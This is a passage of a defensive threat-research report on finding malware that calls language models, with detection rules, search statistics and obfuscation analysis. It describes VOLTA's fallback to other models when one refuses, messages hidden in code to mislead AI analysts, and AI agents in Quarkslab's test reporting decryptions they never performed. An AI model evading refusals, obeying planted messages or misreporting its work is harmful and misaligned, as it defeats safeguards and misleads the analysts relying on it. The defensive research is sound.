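A later find from CAIRN shows why it helps to search for several kinds of trace, even when each is weak. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, a Windows program that steals passwords, payment cards, cryptocurrency wallets and login sessions, then deletes itself. It also gathers details about the victim, such as home address and employer, and sends them to a model. The system prompt tells the model to act as "a forensic intelligence analyst drafting a target assessment". The report must include a section headed "WHAT THEY'RE WORTH", which ranks the victim's assets by how easily a criminal could turn them into money.

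VOLTA's default model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but a rule for Anthropic's domain would miss it because the program sends its requests to OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many companies' models. A rule for client libraries would also miss it, because VOLTA uses none and builds the JSON for each request itself. However, the file contains the path `/v1/chat/completions`, the prompt and the names of three models.

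VOLTA uses the second and third models if the first refuses. It checks each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm not able", and if it finds one, it sends the request to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and then to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rule could therefore look for several refusal phrases in the same file as a chat-completions path. A chatbot app might well contain a list of models, but it has less reason to search replies for refusals. Tools for testing models' safety would also match, and an analyst would have to read their prompts to tell them from malware.

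## How many samples the hunts have found

Searches for API keys and prompts have returned thousands of files, but only a few dozen known samples of LLM-enabled malware. Nearly all the evidence that attackers used some of those samples against real targets concerns LameHug. Reports on "AI malware" often give a single total, so a reader has to check whether it counts files that matched a rule, malware that calls a model, or malware found in attacks.

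### The SentinelLABS retrohunt

In 2025 SentinelLABS ran its YARA rules for API keys over a year of VirusTotal files. More than 7,000 samples matched, and they contained over 6,000 different keys. The number of matches is below VirusTotal's limit of 10,000 per job, so the limit probably didn't cut the results short. If the archive was about as large then as it is now, roughly one file in 70,000 matched.

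Almost all the files were harmless, and about half were Android apps. The low total suggests that the rules left out Google's keys, which are so common in mobile apps that they would probably have produced far more matches.

Some of the matching files were malicious but weren't LLM-enabled malware. One was Rkor, Android ransomware disguised as an AI chat app. An app called "Medusaskils injector" copied an OpenAI key to the clipboard 50 times in a row, for no reason that SentinelLABS could see. Others appear to have been ordinary AI apps that malware had infected, in which case the key belonged to the original app. An analyst therefore can't find LLM-enabled malware just by keeping the matches that antivirus scanners flag.

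### Why harmless software contains keys

An app that sends requests straight from a phone to a model provider needs a key, and anyone who downloads the app can extract it. Developers can avoid this by keeping the key on a server that forwards the app's requests, but then they have to build and run that server. SentinelLABS suggests that developers may have forgotten to remove the keys it found or included them without understanding the risk, or that somebody may have accidentally uploaded a company's internal software to VirusTotal.

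In a typical case, Oversecured, a company that tests the security of mobile apps, found an OpenAI key and the private key to a Google Cloud account in a chatbot app for office work.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked keys and other secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. That is about 4% of the 28.6 million new secrets that GitGuardian found in public code on GitHub that year. Many leaked secrets never end up in a finished program, so these figures don't predict how many files on VirusTotal contain a key. But if harmless matches on VirusTotal also grew by 81% in a year, the same search would return about 12,700 files and exceed the limit for one job. Its precision would also fall unless LLM-enabled malware became more common at the same rate.

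The research group Cybernews analyzed 1.8 million Android apps, focusing on those that advertise AI features. It found at least one embedded secret in 72% of the AI apps, with an average of 5.1 per app, according to SC Media's *Android AI apps expose millions of files due to hardcoded secrets*. Over 81% of the secrets were for Google's cloud services. Keys for OpenAI, Gemini and Claude were relatively rare, TechRadar reports. Their rarity is compatible with the SentinelLABS result, because even a rare mistake produces thousands of matches in an archive of 500 million files.

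How rare model keys are in apps also depends on whether one counts Google's standard keys, some of which can call Gemini. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK found 32 such keys in 22 popular apps with over 500 million users. According to Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access*, Google's guidance for years described the keys as identifiers for billing and project tracking, so developers had no reason to hide them.

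The University of Vienna reports that David Schmidt, Sebastian Schrittwieser and Edgar Weippl studied 10,331 Android and iOS apps and found that developers often delete a secret from a later version but forget to revoke it. VirusTotal may still have the older version, and a retrohunt can match it if somebody uploaded it recently enough. A working key is therefore not evidence that the developer meant to publish it or that the file is malicious.

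### MalTerminal

SentinelLABS named one new malware family, MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4. The operator picks "Ransomware" or "Reverse Shell" from a menu, and GPT-4 writes the code for it. A reverse shell connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands. Because MalTerminal needs an operator, while LameHug and PromptLock run without one, it is closer to a malware generator than to finished malware.

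SentinelLABS found the program together with several related Python scripts:

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `MalTerminal.exe` | Generates ransomware or a reverse shell |
| `testAPI.py` (two files) | Does the same as the Windows program |
| `TestMal2.py` | A version with a more detailed menu |
| `TestMal3.py` | FalconShield, a scanner for suspicious Python files |
| `Defe.py` (two files) | Variants of FalconShield |

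FalconShield, which SentinelLABS calls brittle, checks for certain patterns, asks GPT for a verdict and can write a "malware analysis" report. Someone who wrote both a malware generator and a malware scanner could have been a student, a security tester or a criminal who wanted to test the generator's output. Four of the seven filenames contain "test", which suggests that the author was still experimenting.

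SentinelLABS dated MalTerminal by the OpenAI chat completions endpoint written into the file. OpenAI deprecated that endpoint in early November 2023, so the author probably wrote the program before then. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which leaves a period of about eight months.

The later date limit is less certain than the earlier one. "Deprecated" usually means a company advises developers to stop using a service, but the service may keep working for some time. Programmers also copy old examples without checking whether they are current. SentinelLABS therefore calls MalTerminal "likely" the earliest LLM-enabled malware found so far, and Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, call it "potentially" the earliest.

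If the retrohunt covered the usual 12 months, somebody must have uploaded these files in 2024 or 2025, probably well after their author wrote them. The search would have missed MalTerminal if people had uploaded it only in 2023.

SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack or tried to sell or distribute it. The program may never have been shared except as an upload to VirusTotal.

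### The precision of the key search

SentinelLABS didn't publish how many of the matches were LLM-enabled malware, so nobody outside the company can calculate the search's precision. For a sense of scale, the 15 file hashes it lists for MalTerminal equal about 0.2% of the 7,000 matches.

Reading all the matches would take a long time. At an assumed five minutes per file, 7,000 files would take about 580 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks for one analyst. The result depends heavily on which files count as successes:

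| Files that count as successes | Number | Share of 7,000 | Reading time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal files that SentinelLABS labels as malware | 4 | 0.06% | 146 hours |
| All MalTerminal hashes | 15 | 0.21% | 39 hours |
| All hashes for MalTerminal, LameHug and PromptLock | 39 | 0.56% | 15 hours |

The first row excludes the FalconShield scanners, which the list of 15 hashes probably includes. SentinelLABS describes only seven files, so the purpose of the other eight is unknown. The last row overcounts because it includes PromptLock, which has no commercial key, so a rule for keys can't have found it. The true number could be higher than any of these, since SentinelLABS may have found malware it didn't publish.

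Grouping the files by key would have saved little time. The roughly 7,000 files contained over 6,000 different keys, so most files probably didn't share a key with any other. If each file had contained exactly one key, the analyst would still have had about 6,000 groups to check, which would have taken 500 hours at the same speed.

The rule had a precision of only 0.2%, but it reduced some 500 million files to 7,000. Without it, an analyst would have had little chance of finding MalTerminal. The rule works as a first filter, and its matches need a second one, such as a search for prompts.

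### The Talos count

Ryan Fetterman of Cisco Talos, who led the development of CAIRN, gave another estimate in an interview with Wired, and other outlets repeated it. When LameHug appeared, he expected a "big boom" in malware that uses language models. About a year later, a review of the public record found roughly nine named families, including some research prototypes, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

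Fetterman then used CAIRN to find about 20 more samples. According to Infobae, nobody had publicly reported these before, and Talos has confirmed more families that it has not yet described.

The two numbers can't be added, because the nine are families and the 20 are samples. The 20 samples could be versions of one program or 20 unrelated programs. Some may not call a model, because Talos's definition of AI-integrated malware also covers programs that don't.

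Counts of samples will become harder to interpret if criminals start selling LLM-enabled malware. VOLTA, the password stealer that ranks a victim's assets, has six blanks in its code for settings such as API keys and a Telegram channel. According to Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026), this suggests that the developer compiles a new copy for each customer. Each copy would have its own hash, so 50 customers would produce at least 50 samples of the same program.

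### Which program came first

Help Net Security reports that Talos treats LameHug, from July 2025, as the earliest known AI-integrated malware in the wild. SentinelLABS thinks MalTerminal is probably almost two years older. Both can be right, because "in the wild" means used outside a laboratory or a test. Attackers sent LameHug to Ukrainian officials, but nobody has found MalTerminal in an attack.

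LameHug was written after MalTerminal but reported first, which causes further confusion. Ukraine's CERT-UA reported LameHug on July 17, 2025, and Cato Networks (2025) wrote six days later that it was "being documented as the first known malware" of its kind. That was fair at the time, because SentinelLABS hadn't yet announced MalTerminal. MITRE ATT&CK still described LameHug as the first in an entry created in April 2026, which makes sense if one counts only malware that attackers are known to have used.

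### Unit 42's 405 samples

In August 2026, Unit 42 checked how many of 405 known samples had appeared on its customers' computers. Only 12, or 3%, had. The samples came from VirusTotal, published research and Palo Alto Networks' own malware analysis service, WildFire. A separate check of files that firewalls and computers had sent to WildFire found about 15 to 20 samples.

Unit 42 calls the gap between 405 and 12 the most important number in its analysis, and concludes from it that about 97% of the samples exist only in research collections and test environments. The gap doesn't establish this, because a sample absent from one company's customers could still have infected other people.

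A gap of this size is normal for malware on VirusTotal. Van Liebergen and colleagues found a lower share, under 2%, on the devices of another security company's customers. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different companies and years, and Unit 42 also used other sources. But 3% is no lower than the rate for malware in general, so it gives little reason to think AI-related malware is unusually likely to stay in the laboratory.

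Unit 42's broad definition includes AI-written and AI-branded malware, and Unit 42 doesn't publish how many of the 405 call a model. Readers therefore can't calculate what share of the LLM-enabled ones reached a customer.

The data from customers' computers also cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they can't include samples that attackers first used after that. Unit 42 published its report 14 months after the data end. CERT-UA learned of LameHug on July 10, 2025, and ESET announced PromptLock in August. SentinelLABS puts the discovery of LameHug in June, which would still leave an overlap of only a few weeks.

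None of the 12 samples appears to call a model:

| Family | Samples | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | A model probably helped write it |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Attackers used AI to write code for delivering such malware |
| Rhadamanthys password stealer | 1 | It arrived at the end of an attack that used AI |
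| A malicious Windows library | 1 | Attackers distributed it alongside AI-themed lures |

Unit 42's text mentions seven versions of FunkSec, but its list of hashes has eight, and only eight brings the total to 12.

The study found no LLM-enabled malware on customers' computers, but it covered a period when very little was known to exist, so it is weak evidence about 2026. Recipe Lister was a single sample, yet it appeared at more than 50 organizations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Palo Alto Networks says its software blocked the program every time.

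### Programs whose model calls do little

Even when malware does call a model, the model may contribute almost nothing. An earlier study by Unit 42 examined three very similar programs for stealing browser cookies, system information and lists of files. They call OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo from four places in the code:

1. The first call requests the name of a technique for avoiding detection, such as "Random Delay". The program writes the name to a log file and never uses the technique.
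2. The second sends details of the computer and requests a delay of between one and five seconds. The program does wait that long, but without an answer it simply waits two seconds.
3. The third requests the name of a way to disguise network traffic, such as "Base64 Encode". This also goes into a log, and the traffic stays as it was.
4. The fourth requests a short, professional-sounding message. The program attaches it to the stolen data in a web header, next to another header announcing that a language model has "enhanced" the request.

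Unit 42 calls this "AI theater". The headers and logs make the program easier for defenders to notice. One log ends with the line "LLM INTEGRATION: 100% OPERATIONAL". These copies send the stolen data to an address on the same computer, so they were probably tests.

The same study describes a dropper (a program that installs other malware) that makes a more useful call to a model. It gathers the list of running programs, network details, connected USB drives and other information, and sends it all to GPT-4 with instructions to judge whether the computer is a safe place to run. The model must reply with "execute" set to true or false, a confidence level and a reason. If the value is true, the dropper starts Sliver, an open-source tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use. In one log, the model returned false because the list included `sysmon.exe`, a Windows monitoring program, and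 the dropper waited to try again.

Malware authors normally do this with a fixed list of programs to avoid, which an analyst can read in the file. When a model makes the decision, the analyst can read the question but can't be sure which program will lead to a refusal. That unpredictability is an advantage for the dropper, although a fixed list would be faster and would work offline.

All four files count as LLM-enabled malware because they call a model while they run. Searching for keys, prompts or endpoints can't distinguish the dropper from malware that calls a model only for show, because both contain the same kinds of traces. An analyst has to follow the model's answer through the code and see whether it affects what the program does.

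### Samples used against victims

SentinelLABS and Unit 42 together list 43 hashes for the five programs in this table:

| Program | Hashes | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug | 17 | Attackers emailed it to Ukrainian officials |
| MalTerminal | 15 | None found |
| PromptLock | 7 | None; university researchers built it as a prototype |
| The three stealers | 3 | None reported; they send data to the same computer |
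| The Sliver dropper | 1 | None reported |

Only LameHug has documented use against real targets, and it accounts for 17 of the 43 hashes. CERT-UA's report establishes that officials received the emails, but not how many opened the attachment or lost documents.

The two programs that Talos found later do little to change this. Fetterman had no confirmation that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. According to Infobae's *Un virus que roba contraseñas usa chatbots de IA* (2026), Talos didn't investigate whether criminals were using VOLTA, and its report mentions no confirmed victims. Criminals could still be using it, since it is a mature password stealer that works without its AI feature and seems designed for sale.

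VOLTA deletes itself after it runs, but it leaves a file called `volta_debug.txt`, which records what it stole and whether its request to the model succeeded. If victims keep that file, as Talos recommends, investigators could learn both that an attack happened and that the model played a part. For most other samples, investigators can't establish either from an archive.

### Why recall is unknown

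Nobody can calculate the recall of these searches, because nobody knows how many LLM-enabled samples the archive contains. Even if SentinelLABS had read all 7,000 of its matches, it would not have learned how many samples its search missed.

One partial test of a rule's recall is to run it on malware that people found in some other way. A rule limited to OpenAI and Anthropic keys misses both LameHug and PromptLock. Two families are far too few to estimate a percentage, but they show that this rule's recall is well below 100%.

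Comparing two separate searches could give a better estimate. Biologists use this method to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If one search finds *a* samples, another finds *b*, and *m* samples are in both sets, the estimated total is:

total = (a × b) / m

Suppose one company finds 30 samples and another finds 20, with 10 in common. The first company found half of the second company's samples, so it has probably found about half of all samples, and the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. Together the companies have found 40 different samples, which leaves about 20 undiscovered.

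SentinelLABS and Talos haven't published complete lists of what they found, so outsiders can't do this calculation yet. Talos's 20 unreported samples suggest that the public record was far from complete, although some of them may be newer than the SentinelLABS search.

Even with full lists, the method would probably underestimate the total. It assumes that a sample found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. But both companies look for readable keys, prompts and endpoints, so they tend to find and miss the same samples. If the archive in the example also held 60 samples with no readable traces, both companies would miss them, and the estimate would still be 60 when the true total was 120.

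## Hiding keys and prompts inside the file

A file can contain a key and a prompt that no ordinary string rule matches, because the program stores them in another form and restores them when it runs. Malware authors have long hidden other text this way, so defenders already have replies to the usual methods:

| How the program stores the text | What a scanner reads | What defenders do |
|---|---|---|
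| Encoded, for example in Base64 | Letters and digits, but no English words | Search for the encoded form |
| Encrypted | Bytes that look random | Find the decryption routine and run it |
| Split into pieces | Short fragments, often far apart | Emulate the code that joins them |
| Compressed | Bytes that look random, usually after a recognizable header | Decompress the data and scan again |
| Packed, with the whole program compressed or encrypted behind a small loader | The loader and a large block of random-looking bytes | Unpack the file, or scan its memory while it runs |

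### What YARA can decode

YARA can search for simple encodings without any other tool. The Base64 form of a phrase depends on where in a three-byte group it starts. The modifier `base64`, placed after a text string in a rule, makes YARA look for all three forms. For the prompt opening "You are a", they are:

| Bytes before the phrase | What YARA looks for |
|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 and so on | `WW91IGFyZSBh` |
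| 1, 4, 7 and so on | `lvdSBhcmUgY` |
| 2, 5, 8 and so on | `Zb3UgYXJlIG` |

The last two are shorter because YARA leaves out characters at the ends that also depend on the neighboring text.

The modifier `xor` looks for the string after XOR with every possible single byte, including zero, which leaves the text unchanged. A rule for hidden keys and prompts could use both:

```
rule encoded_key_or_prompt
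{
    strings:
        $prompt1 = "Return only command" base64
        $prompt2 = "Return only command" xor
        $key1 = "sk-ant-api03-" base64
        $key2 = "sk-ant-api03-" xor
    condition:
        any of them
}
```

Each string appears twice because YARA doesn't allow both modifiers on one string. The rule would miss text that had been XORed and then encoded in Base64, as the messages in Akamai's trojan were. Neither modifier works with `nocase`, so the rule would need separate lines to match "return only command" without the capital.

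Both modifiers also work only on text strings, not on regular expressions, so a rule can look for the fixed start of an encoded key but can't check the characters after it. This matters little for Anthropic keys, which have a 13-character prefix, but it makes the search useless for Hugging Face keys, because `hf_` has only three characters. With 256 possible XOR bytes, any three random bytes have a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching, so compressed data produces about 16 false matches per megabyte.

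A malware author can defeat the modifiers with fairly small changes. `base64` accepts a different 64-character alphabet, but the analyst has to know it, and there are about 10^89 ways to order the standard one. `xor` only finds strings that were XORed with the same byte throughout. For example, it would find "role" XORed with 1 ("snmd"), but not "role" XORed alternately with 1 and 2 ("smmg").

Check Point Research found that Skynet, the program with a message for AI analysts, encrypts most of its strings by XOR with a longer repeating key of 16 bytes. Skynet isn't LLM-enabled malware, but the same method would work on a prompt.

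A repeating XOR key hides prompts less well than most strings because prompts are longer. With a 16-byte key, bytes 16 positions apart are XORed with the same key byte, so XORing them with each other cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two original characters. LameHug's instruction "Return only commands, without markdown." has 39 characters, which gives 23 such values. A search tool could look for that sequence without knowing the key, but YARA has no modifier for this, so analysts would need a separate program.

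### Recovering encrypted and split text

Modern encryption leaves no such pattern. But a program that decrypts its own prompt without outside help has to contain both the decryption routine and its key. Quarkslab, a security company that also designs software protection, calls a program that contains everything needed to produce its own secrets "broken by design". An analyst can recover the prompt by finding the decryption routine and running it, without having to break the encryption.

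FLOSS, a free tool from the security company Mandiant, automatically recovers hidden strings from Windows programs. It looks for functions that probably decode text, runs them in an emulator (software that imitates a processor), and lists the strings they produce. It also recovers strings that a program assembles a few characters at a time. A YARA rule could look for the pieces instead, but a fragment such as `api` appears in most software, so requiring several such fragments in one file doesn't help much.

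These tools don't detect every decoding routine, and emulation takes far longer than a string search. An analyst would usually run FLOSS on files already under suspicion, then apply the ordinary rules for keys and prompts to its output.

### Compressed and packed programs

Compression hides text even when the author has no wish to hide it, as in LameHug's PyInstaller bundles. Analysts undo this in three steps:

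1. An extraction tool reads the list of bundled files inside the program and decompresses each one.
2. The result includes compiled Python files, which contain instructions for Python's interpreter. Text strings usually remain readable in them, so a YARA rule can match at this stage.
3. A decompiler turns the instructions back into approximate source code.

Unpacking a file may only expose another layer of obfuscation. In *From PyInstaller to XWorm V7.4*, Pandit, Shingare and Swami (2026) extracted a compiled Python file from a PyInstaller program and found several more layers around a remote access trojan. The trojan was conventional malware, but its author had clearly put more effort into hiding code than LameHug's author did.

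Accounts of LameHug differ on whether its prompts were encoded. Simonovich describes them as Base64 in general, while Li and Moutos found Base64 only in the newer version. Splunk likewise attributes the encoding to just one variant, the one that uploads stolen data by web request, which is also the newer one. The same prompts therefore needed different treatment in different files:

| LameHug file | How it stores the prompts | What a string rule needs |
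|---|---|---|
| `image.py` | Plain text in a script | Nothing more |
| `AI_generator_uncensored_Canvas_PRO_v0.9.exe` | Plain text in a compressed bundle | Unpacking |
| `Додаток.pif` ("Attachment.pif") | Base64 in a compressed bundle | Unpacking and the `base64` modifier |

Simonovich thinks the encoding was meant to hide the malware's purpose. It may also have been a convenience, since the same variant stores its decoy PDF in Base64, a common way to embed a file in a script.

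Compression and encryption can themselves attract attention, because they raise a file's entropy, a measure of how evenly it uses the possible byte values:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i. H reaches its maximum, 8 bits per byte, when all 256 values are equally common. Unit 42 reports an entropy of 0.999970, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, for Recipe Lister, the trojan posing as a recipe app. The high entropy and an unusual signing certificate helped flag the file, which had at first escaped detection because its signature was valid.

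Entropy is much less useful for finding a hidden prompt. Base64 uses only 64 characters, so its entropy can't exceed 6 bits per character. XOR with a single byte doesn't change entropy, because it only replaces each byte value with another. Even a strongly encrypted prompt of two kilobytes would make up about 0.01% of a program the size of CLOSEDQUORUM. High entropy across a whole file usually comes from compression, which is common in harmless installers.

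### Scanning memory

A program can hide its key and prompt in the file, but it has to restore both before it sends a request, because the provider accepts only the exact key and the model needs a prompt it can process. The program encrypts the request for transmission only after assembling it, so the key and prompt are readable in its memory for a time.

YARA can scan the memory of a running program with the same rules it uses for files. An analyst may need to remove conditions on file size, which don't apply to a running program, but the patterns for keys and prompts can stay the same. Scanning memory works against every method in the table at the start of this section, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one the malware uses. It also works if the key has been revoked, because the program has to build the request before the provider can refuse it.

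The scan has to happen at the right time, though. In one log from the Sliver dropper, which has GPT-4 judge whether a computer is safe to infect, the program sent its request 72 seconds after it started. A scan after 30 seconds might find the prompt only in its hidden, stored form, and a scan after the request could be too late if the program had erased the text.

Recording the request the malware sends to the model avoids this problem. The dropper's prompt, as Unit 42 published it, includes a test machine's username and part of its process list, so it evidently comes from a live run. The recorded prompt would have been the same if the author had encrypted it in the file.

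Memory scanning can't replace a retrohunt, because running each of 500 million files for one minute would take about 950 years of machine time, and some wouldn't send a request within that minute. It makes more sense for a short list of suspicious files, or in security software that watches the programs on a customer's computer. Automated analysis systems can use it too. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the company's AI system for reverse engineering suspicious files, which has tools that include sandboxes for memory analysis.

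### What known malware hides

Most known LLM-enabled malware does little to hide its prompts. SonicWall describes PromptLock's prompts as hardcoded natural language, and CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA also contain readable prompts. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro call hardcoding keys and prompts a fundamental flaw in much current LLM-enabled malware.

The malware authors often knew how to hide data and code. According to SC Media, CLOSEDQUORUM encrypts stolen data with AES-256-GCM, a strong modern method, and then encodes it in Base64. The Sliver dropper's author encrypted the code the dropper installs. Perhaps they thought of the prompt as a setting rather than something that could give the program away.

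The three password stealers with mostly useless calls to GPT-3.5 are an exception. Their author obfuscated them with ConfuserEx 2, a general-purpose tool for Microsoft .NET programs. Unit 42 still recovered all four prompts and the names of the functions that sent them.

Analysts found several of these programs by searching for readable text, so the examples probably make hiding look rarer than it is. LameHug is better evidence because it was discovered through its emails instead, and one of its two versions had encoded prompts.

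No published study has measured how much obfuscation reduces the number of samples that key and prompt hunts find. A reasonable test would take LLM-enabled samples found by other means, run the hunting rules on the files as uploaded, then run them again on the unpacked files and on memory. The difference would show how many matches the rules missed only because of how the files stored their text. So few families are known that even a careful test would give only a rough answer for now.

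### The Pyramid of Pain

In 2013, the security researcher David Bianco proposed the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators (the traces defenders use to detect an attack) by how hard they are for attackers to change. From the bottom, the levels are file hashes, IP addresses, domain names, network and host artifacts, tools, and tactics, techniques and procedures (an attacker's general ways of working). Bianco argued that attackers can get around a blocked hash with almost no effort, but may have to change their approach completely if defenders can detect their techniques.

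Bianco's pyramid has no level for keys or prompts, but they can be compared with the existing ones:

| Trace | Closest level | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| One API key | IP addresses | Another key and a new build |
| A model provider's address | Between domain names and artifacts | Another provider, and usually another model |
| A prompt's wording | Network and host artifacts | New wording and new tests |
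| Having a model write or choose the attack's next step | Techniques | A different kind of program |

An attacker can easily replace an embedded key, because the program works the same with any valid key. CLOSEDQUORUM's developer apparently planned to insert each customer's keys at compile time, so replacing them would be routine. Replacing a key is slightly harder than changing a file's hash, since the attacker has to buy or steal another key. A rule that matches the format of a provider's keys is harder to evade than one that matches a single key, because an attacker can't get an Anthropic key in a different format. To evade the format rule, the attacker has to hide the key or change providers.

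An endpoint is harder for an attacker to change than a key. An attacker can move a private server to a new domain in minutes, but can't move OpenAI's. Switching to another provider may take only a new address, key and model name, because many services accept the same kind of request. But the new model may respond differently to the old prompts, so the attacker should test them again. Switching takes less work for malware like VOLTA, which already reaches several companies' models through one forwarding service.

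The wording of a prompt takes more effort to change because nobody can be sure how a model will respond to the new version. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* examines cases in which model-written code varied from run to run and seems to have failed a number of times, partly because of the models' safety rules. To be 95% confident that a new prompt fails less than once in 20 runs, an attacker would need 59 successful runs in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

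That is a minor obstacle, because the requests cost very little and another model could suggest new wordings and check the results automatically.

Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security ranks these traces differently. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Kaye calls hashes and domains "reasonably durable" but says a prompt pattern tends to stop working when the model changes. Kaye was discussing what AI companies should share about abuse of their platforms, where prompts can change with every conversation. A prompt inside a malicious file stays the same after a model update, so a rule for it will still match that file. But if the update makes the prompt fail, the attacker has to rewrite it, and the old rule may miss the new version.

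Obfuscation lets an attacker avoid most of the work of rewording and retesting a prompt. In LameHug's newer version, for example, encoding a prompt changes the string in the file but not the text that reaches the model, so the attacker doesn't have to test it again. A rule for a prompt's stored form therefore belongs near the bottom of the pyramid. Only a rule that matches the decoded text, in memory or in the request, forces the attacker to reword the prompt.

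### Whether AI analysis makes hiding pointless

Obfuscation helps attackers because they can apply it in seconds, while an analyst may need hours to undo it. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* tested how much a language model changes this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover a password from a small program by static analysis, meaning without running the program. It could write its own scripts and use a professional disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions. A second instance of the model supervised each attempt and stopped it if it wasn't making progress.

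Elastic made 22 versions of the program with Tigress, an academic obfuscation tool. Two attempts hung for technical reasons, which left 20:

| Version | Solved | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No obfuscation | 1 | 1 |
| One method | 4 | 6 |
| Two methods | 3 | 6 |
| Several layers | 0 | 7 |

The model solved the unprotected version in under two minutes for $0.43. Of the single protection methods, encoding the program's constants is the closest to hiding a prompt. It raised the time to nearly ten minutes and the cost to $1.65, but the model still solved the program. Elastic reports an average cost of $2.39 for successful runs and $4.83 for failed ones, although its list of individual runs gives slightly lower averages.

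Elastic then applied Tigress's most aggressive settings to six of the obfuscated versions that the model had solved. The model solved all six again. The cost of solving one rose 4.5 times, to $6.60, while another became slightly cheaper. Adding layers of obfuscation had a much greater effect than strengthening a single layer.

In the second part of the project, Elastic used the same model to design obfuscation that would defeat it. One instance wrote a version, another tried to break it, and the record of that attempt showed what to improve. Three designs eventually defeated the model. One wrapped the program in 100,000 layers of encryption, and the model spent 56 minutes and about $10 without getting through them. An ordinary computer runs the same program in about 55 milliseconds. Elastic also hid messages in the code to make the model stop early or reach a false conclusion, but none of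 the messages worked.

The password in this test was never stored in the program, so the model had to work out an algorithm and reverse it. Recovering a prompt is often easier, because the program has to decode the prompt for its own use. The model also wasn't allowed to run code, which made the test harder than real analysis. Elastic expects that part of the attackers' advantage to shrink as AI analysts get tools for running programs.

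In 2026, Quarkslab tested a case closer to a hidden prompt by giving AI agents programs with hidden strings and letting them use debuggers and emulators. The agents usually found the encrypted data and the code that decoded it, ran that code, and printed the result. When Quarkslab set its time limit, recovery took about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab never saw an agent undo the obfuscation itself, because running the decoder was easier.

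The agents' reports weren't always trustworthy. One agent found a list of the correct strings in its workspace and then described a decryption it had never performed. Another delivered a script that was supposed to emulate the program but only printed the answer. Agents also mistook Quarkslab's harmless protection code for a backdoor that contacted an attacker's server. Such mistakes could add false positives to a malware hunt. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, who tested three agents on 24 reverse-engineering tasks, list four common weaknesses, including too much trust in what the agent observes. An analyst should therefore check that a recovered prompt comes from the file, for example by finding it in the program's memory.

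AI analysis is too expensive to run on every file. At $2.39 per file, examining the 7,000 matches from SentinelLABS's key search would cost about $17,000, which a security company could afford, but examining all 500 million files in a retrohunt would cost about $1.2 billion. The key search would miss a file with a well-hidden key and prompt, so an analyst would first need another reason to examine it, such as a victim's report or suspicious behavior.

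## Keeping keys and prompts out of the file

A program needs a key and a prompt to call a model, but it can get either one after it starts. Unpacking and decoding can't recover text that was never in the file. By late 2026 analysts had described several programs that contain no key, including one that also contains no prompt.

### Keys from the attacker's server

In February 2026, ESET described PromptSpy, Android malware that gives its operators remote control of a phone. It uses Google's Gemini only to keep itself running. Many phones let the user lock an app in the list of recent apps so that nothing closes it, but the gesture differs between manufacturers. PromptSpy sends Gemini a text description of everything on the screen, including the position of each button, and Gemini replies with the next tap or swipe. PromptSpy performs it and sends a description of the new screen, repeating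 the process until Gemini confirms that the app is locked.

PromptSpy's prompt and choice of model are fixed in its code, but its Gemini key comes from the attackers' server. A search for Google's key formats would therefore miss the malware, but a search for common prompt phrasings could find it, because the prompt begins "You are an Android automation assistant" and specifies a reply in JSON. The scanner would first have to unpack the file, since the malicious app is stored inside another app that installs it. A model that scored the prompt for malice might well classify it as harmless, because a tool for testing phone apps could contain almost the same text.

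If Google revokes the key, the attackers can put a new one on their server without building a new version of the malware. This protects them better than LameHug's hundreds of spare keys, which its attackers couldn't replace once they had sent out the file. But PromptSpy depends on a server whose numeric address is in its code, so anyone who blocks that address cuts off the key. The attackers lose little by keeping the key there, since blocking the server would also stop their remote control. An analyst who runs a sample while the server is up may also be able to record the key and report it.

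ESET had not seen PromptSpy on its customers' devices and thinks it may be a proof of concept. But the samples came from a dedicated website, and once installed, they opened a page on a second site that probably imitated a bank. ESET thinks the attackers mainly targeted users in Argentina and doesn't rule out real attacks.

### The victim's own key

*NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a command-and-control framework with built-in AI that Cisco Talos observed in the wild. The framework consists of an implant on the victim's Windows computer and a control panel for the operator. According to *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026), the operator enters a prompt and chooses a model in the panel. The implant sends the request to OpenAI from the victim's computer and returns the answer, so the operator can have a model analyze stolen data without first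 moving it elsewhere.

If the operator doesn't supply a key, the implant looks on the infected computer for `OPENAI_API_KEY`, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) where many developers keep their own key. The victim then pays for the requests, and OpenAI logs them under the victim's key.

With this design, the file needs neither a key nor a prompt, and a rule can't match a prompt that the operator hasn't written yet. The implant contains code for calling OpenAI, and the name of the variable may be readable, but that name is a poor search term. OpenAI's Python library looks for the same variable, so a lot of harmless software contains the name. An analyst would have to combine it with other evidence, such as code for recording keystrokes.

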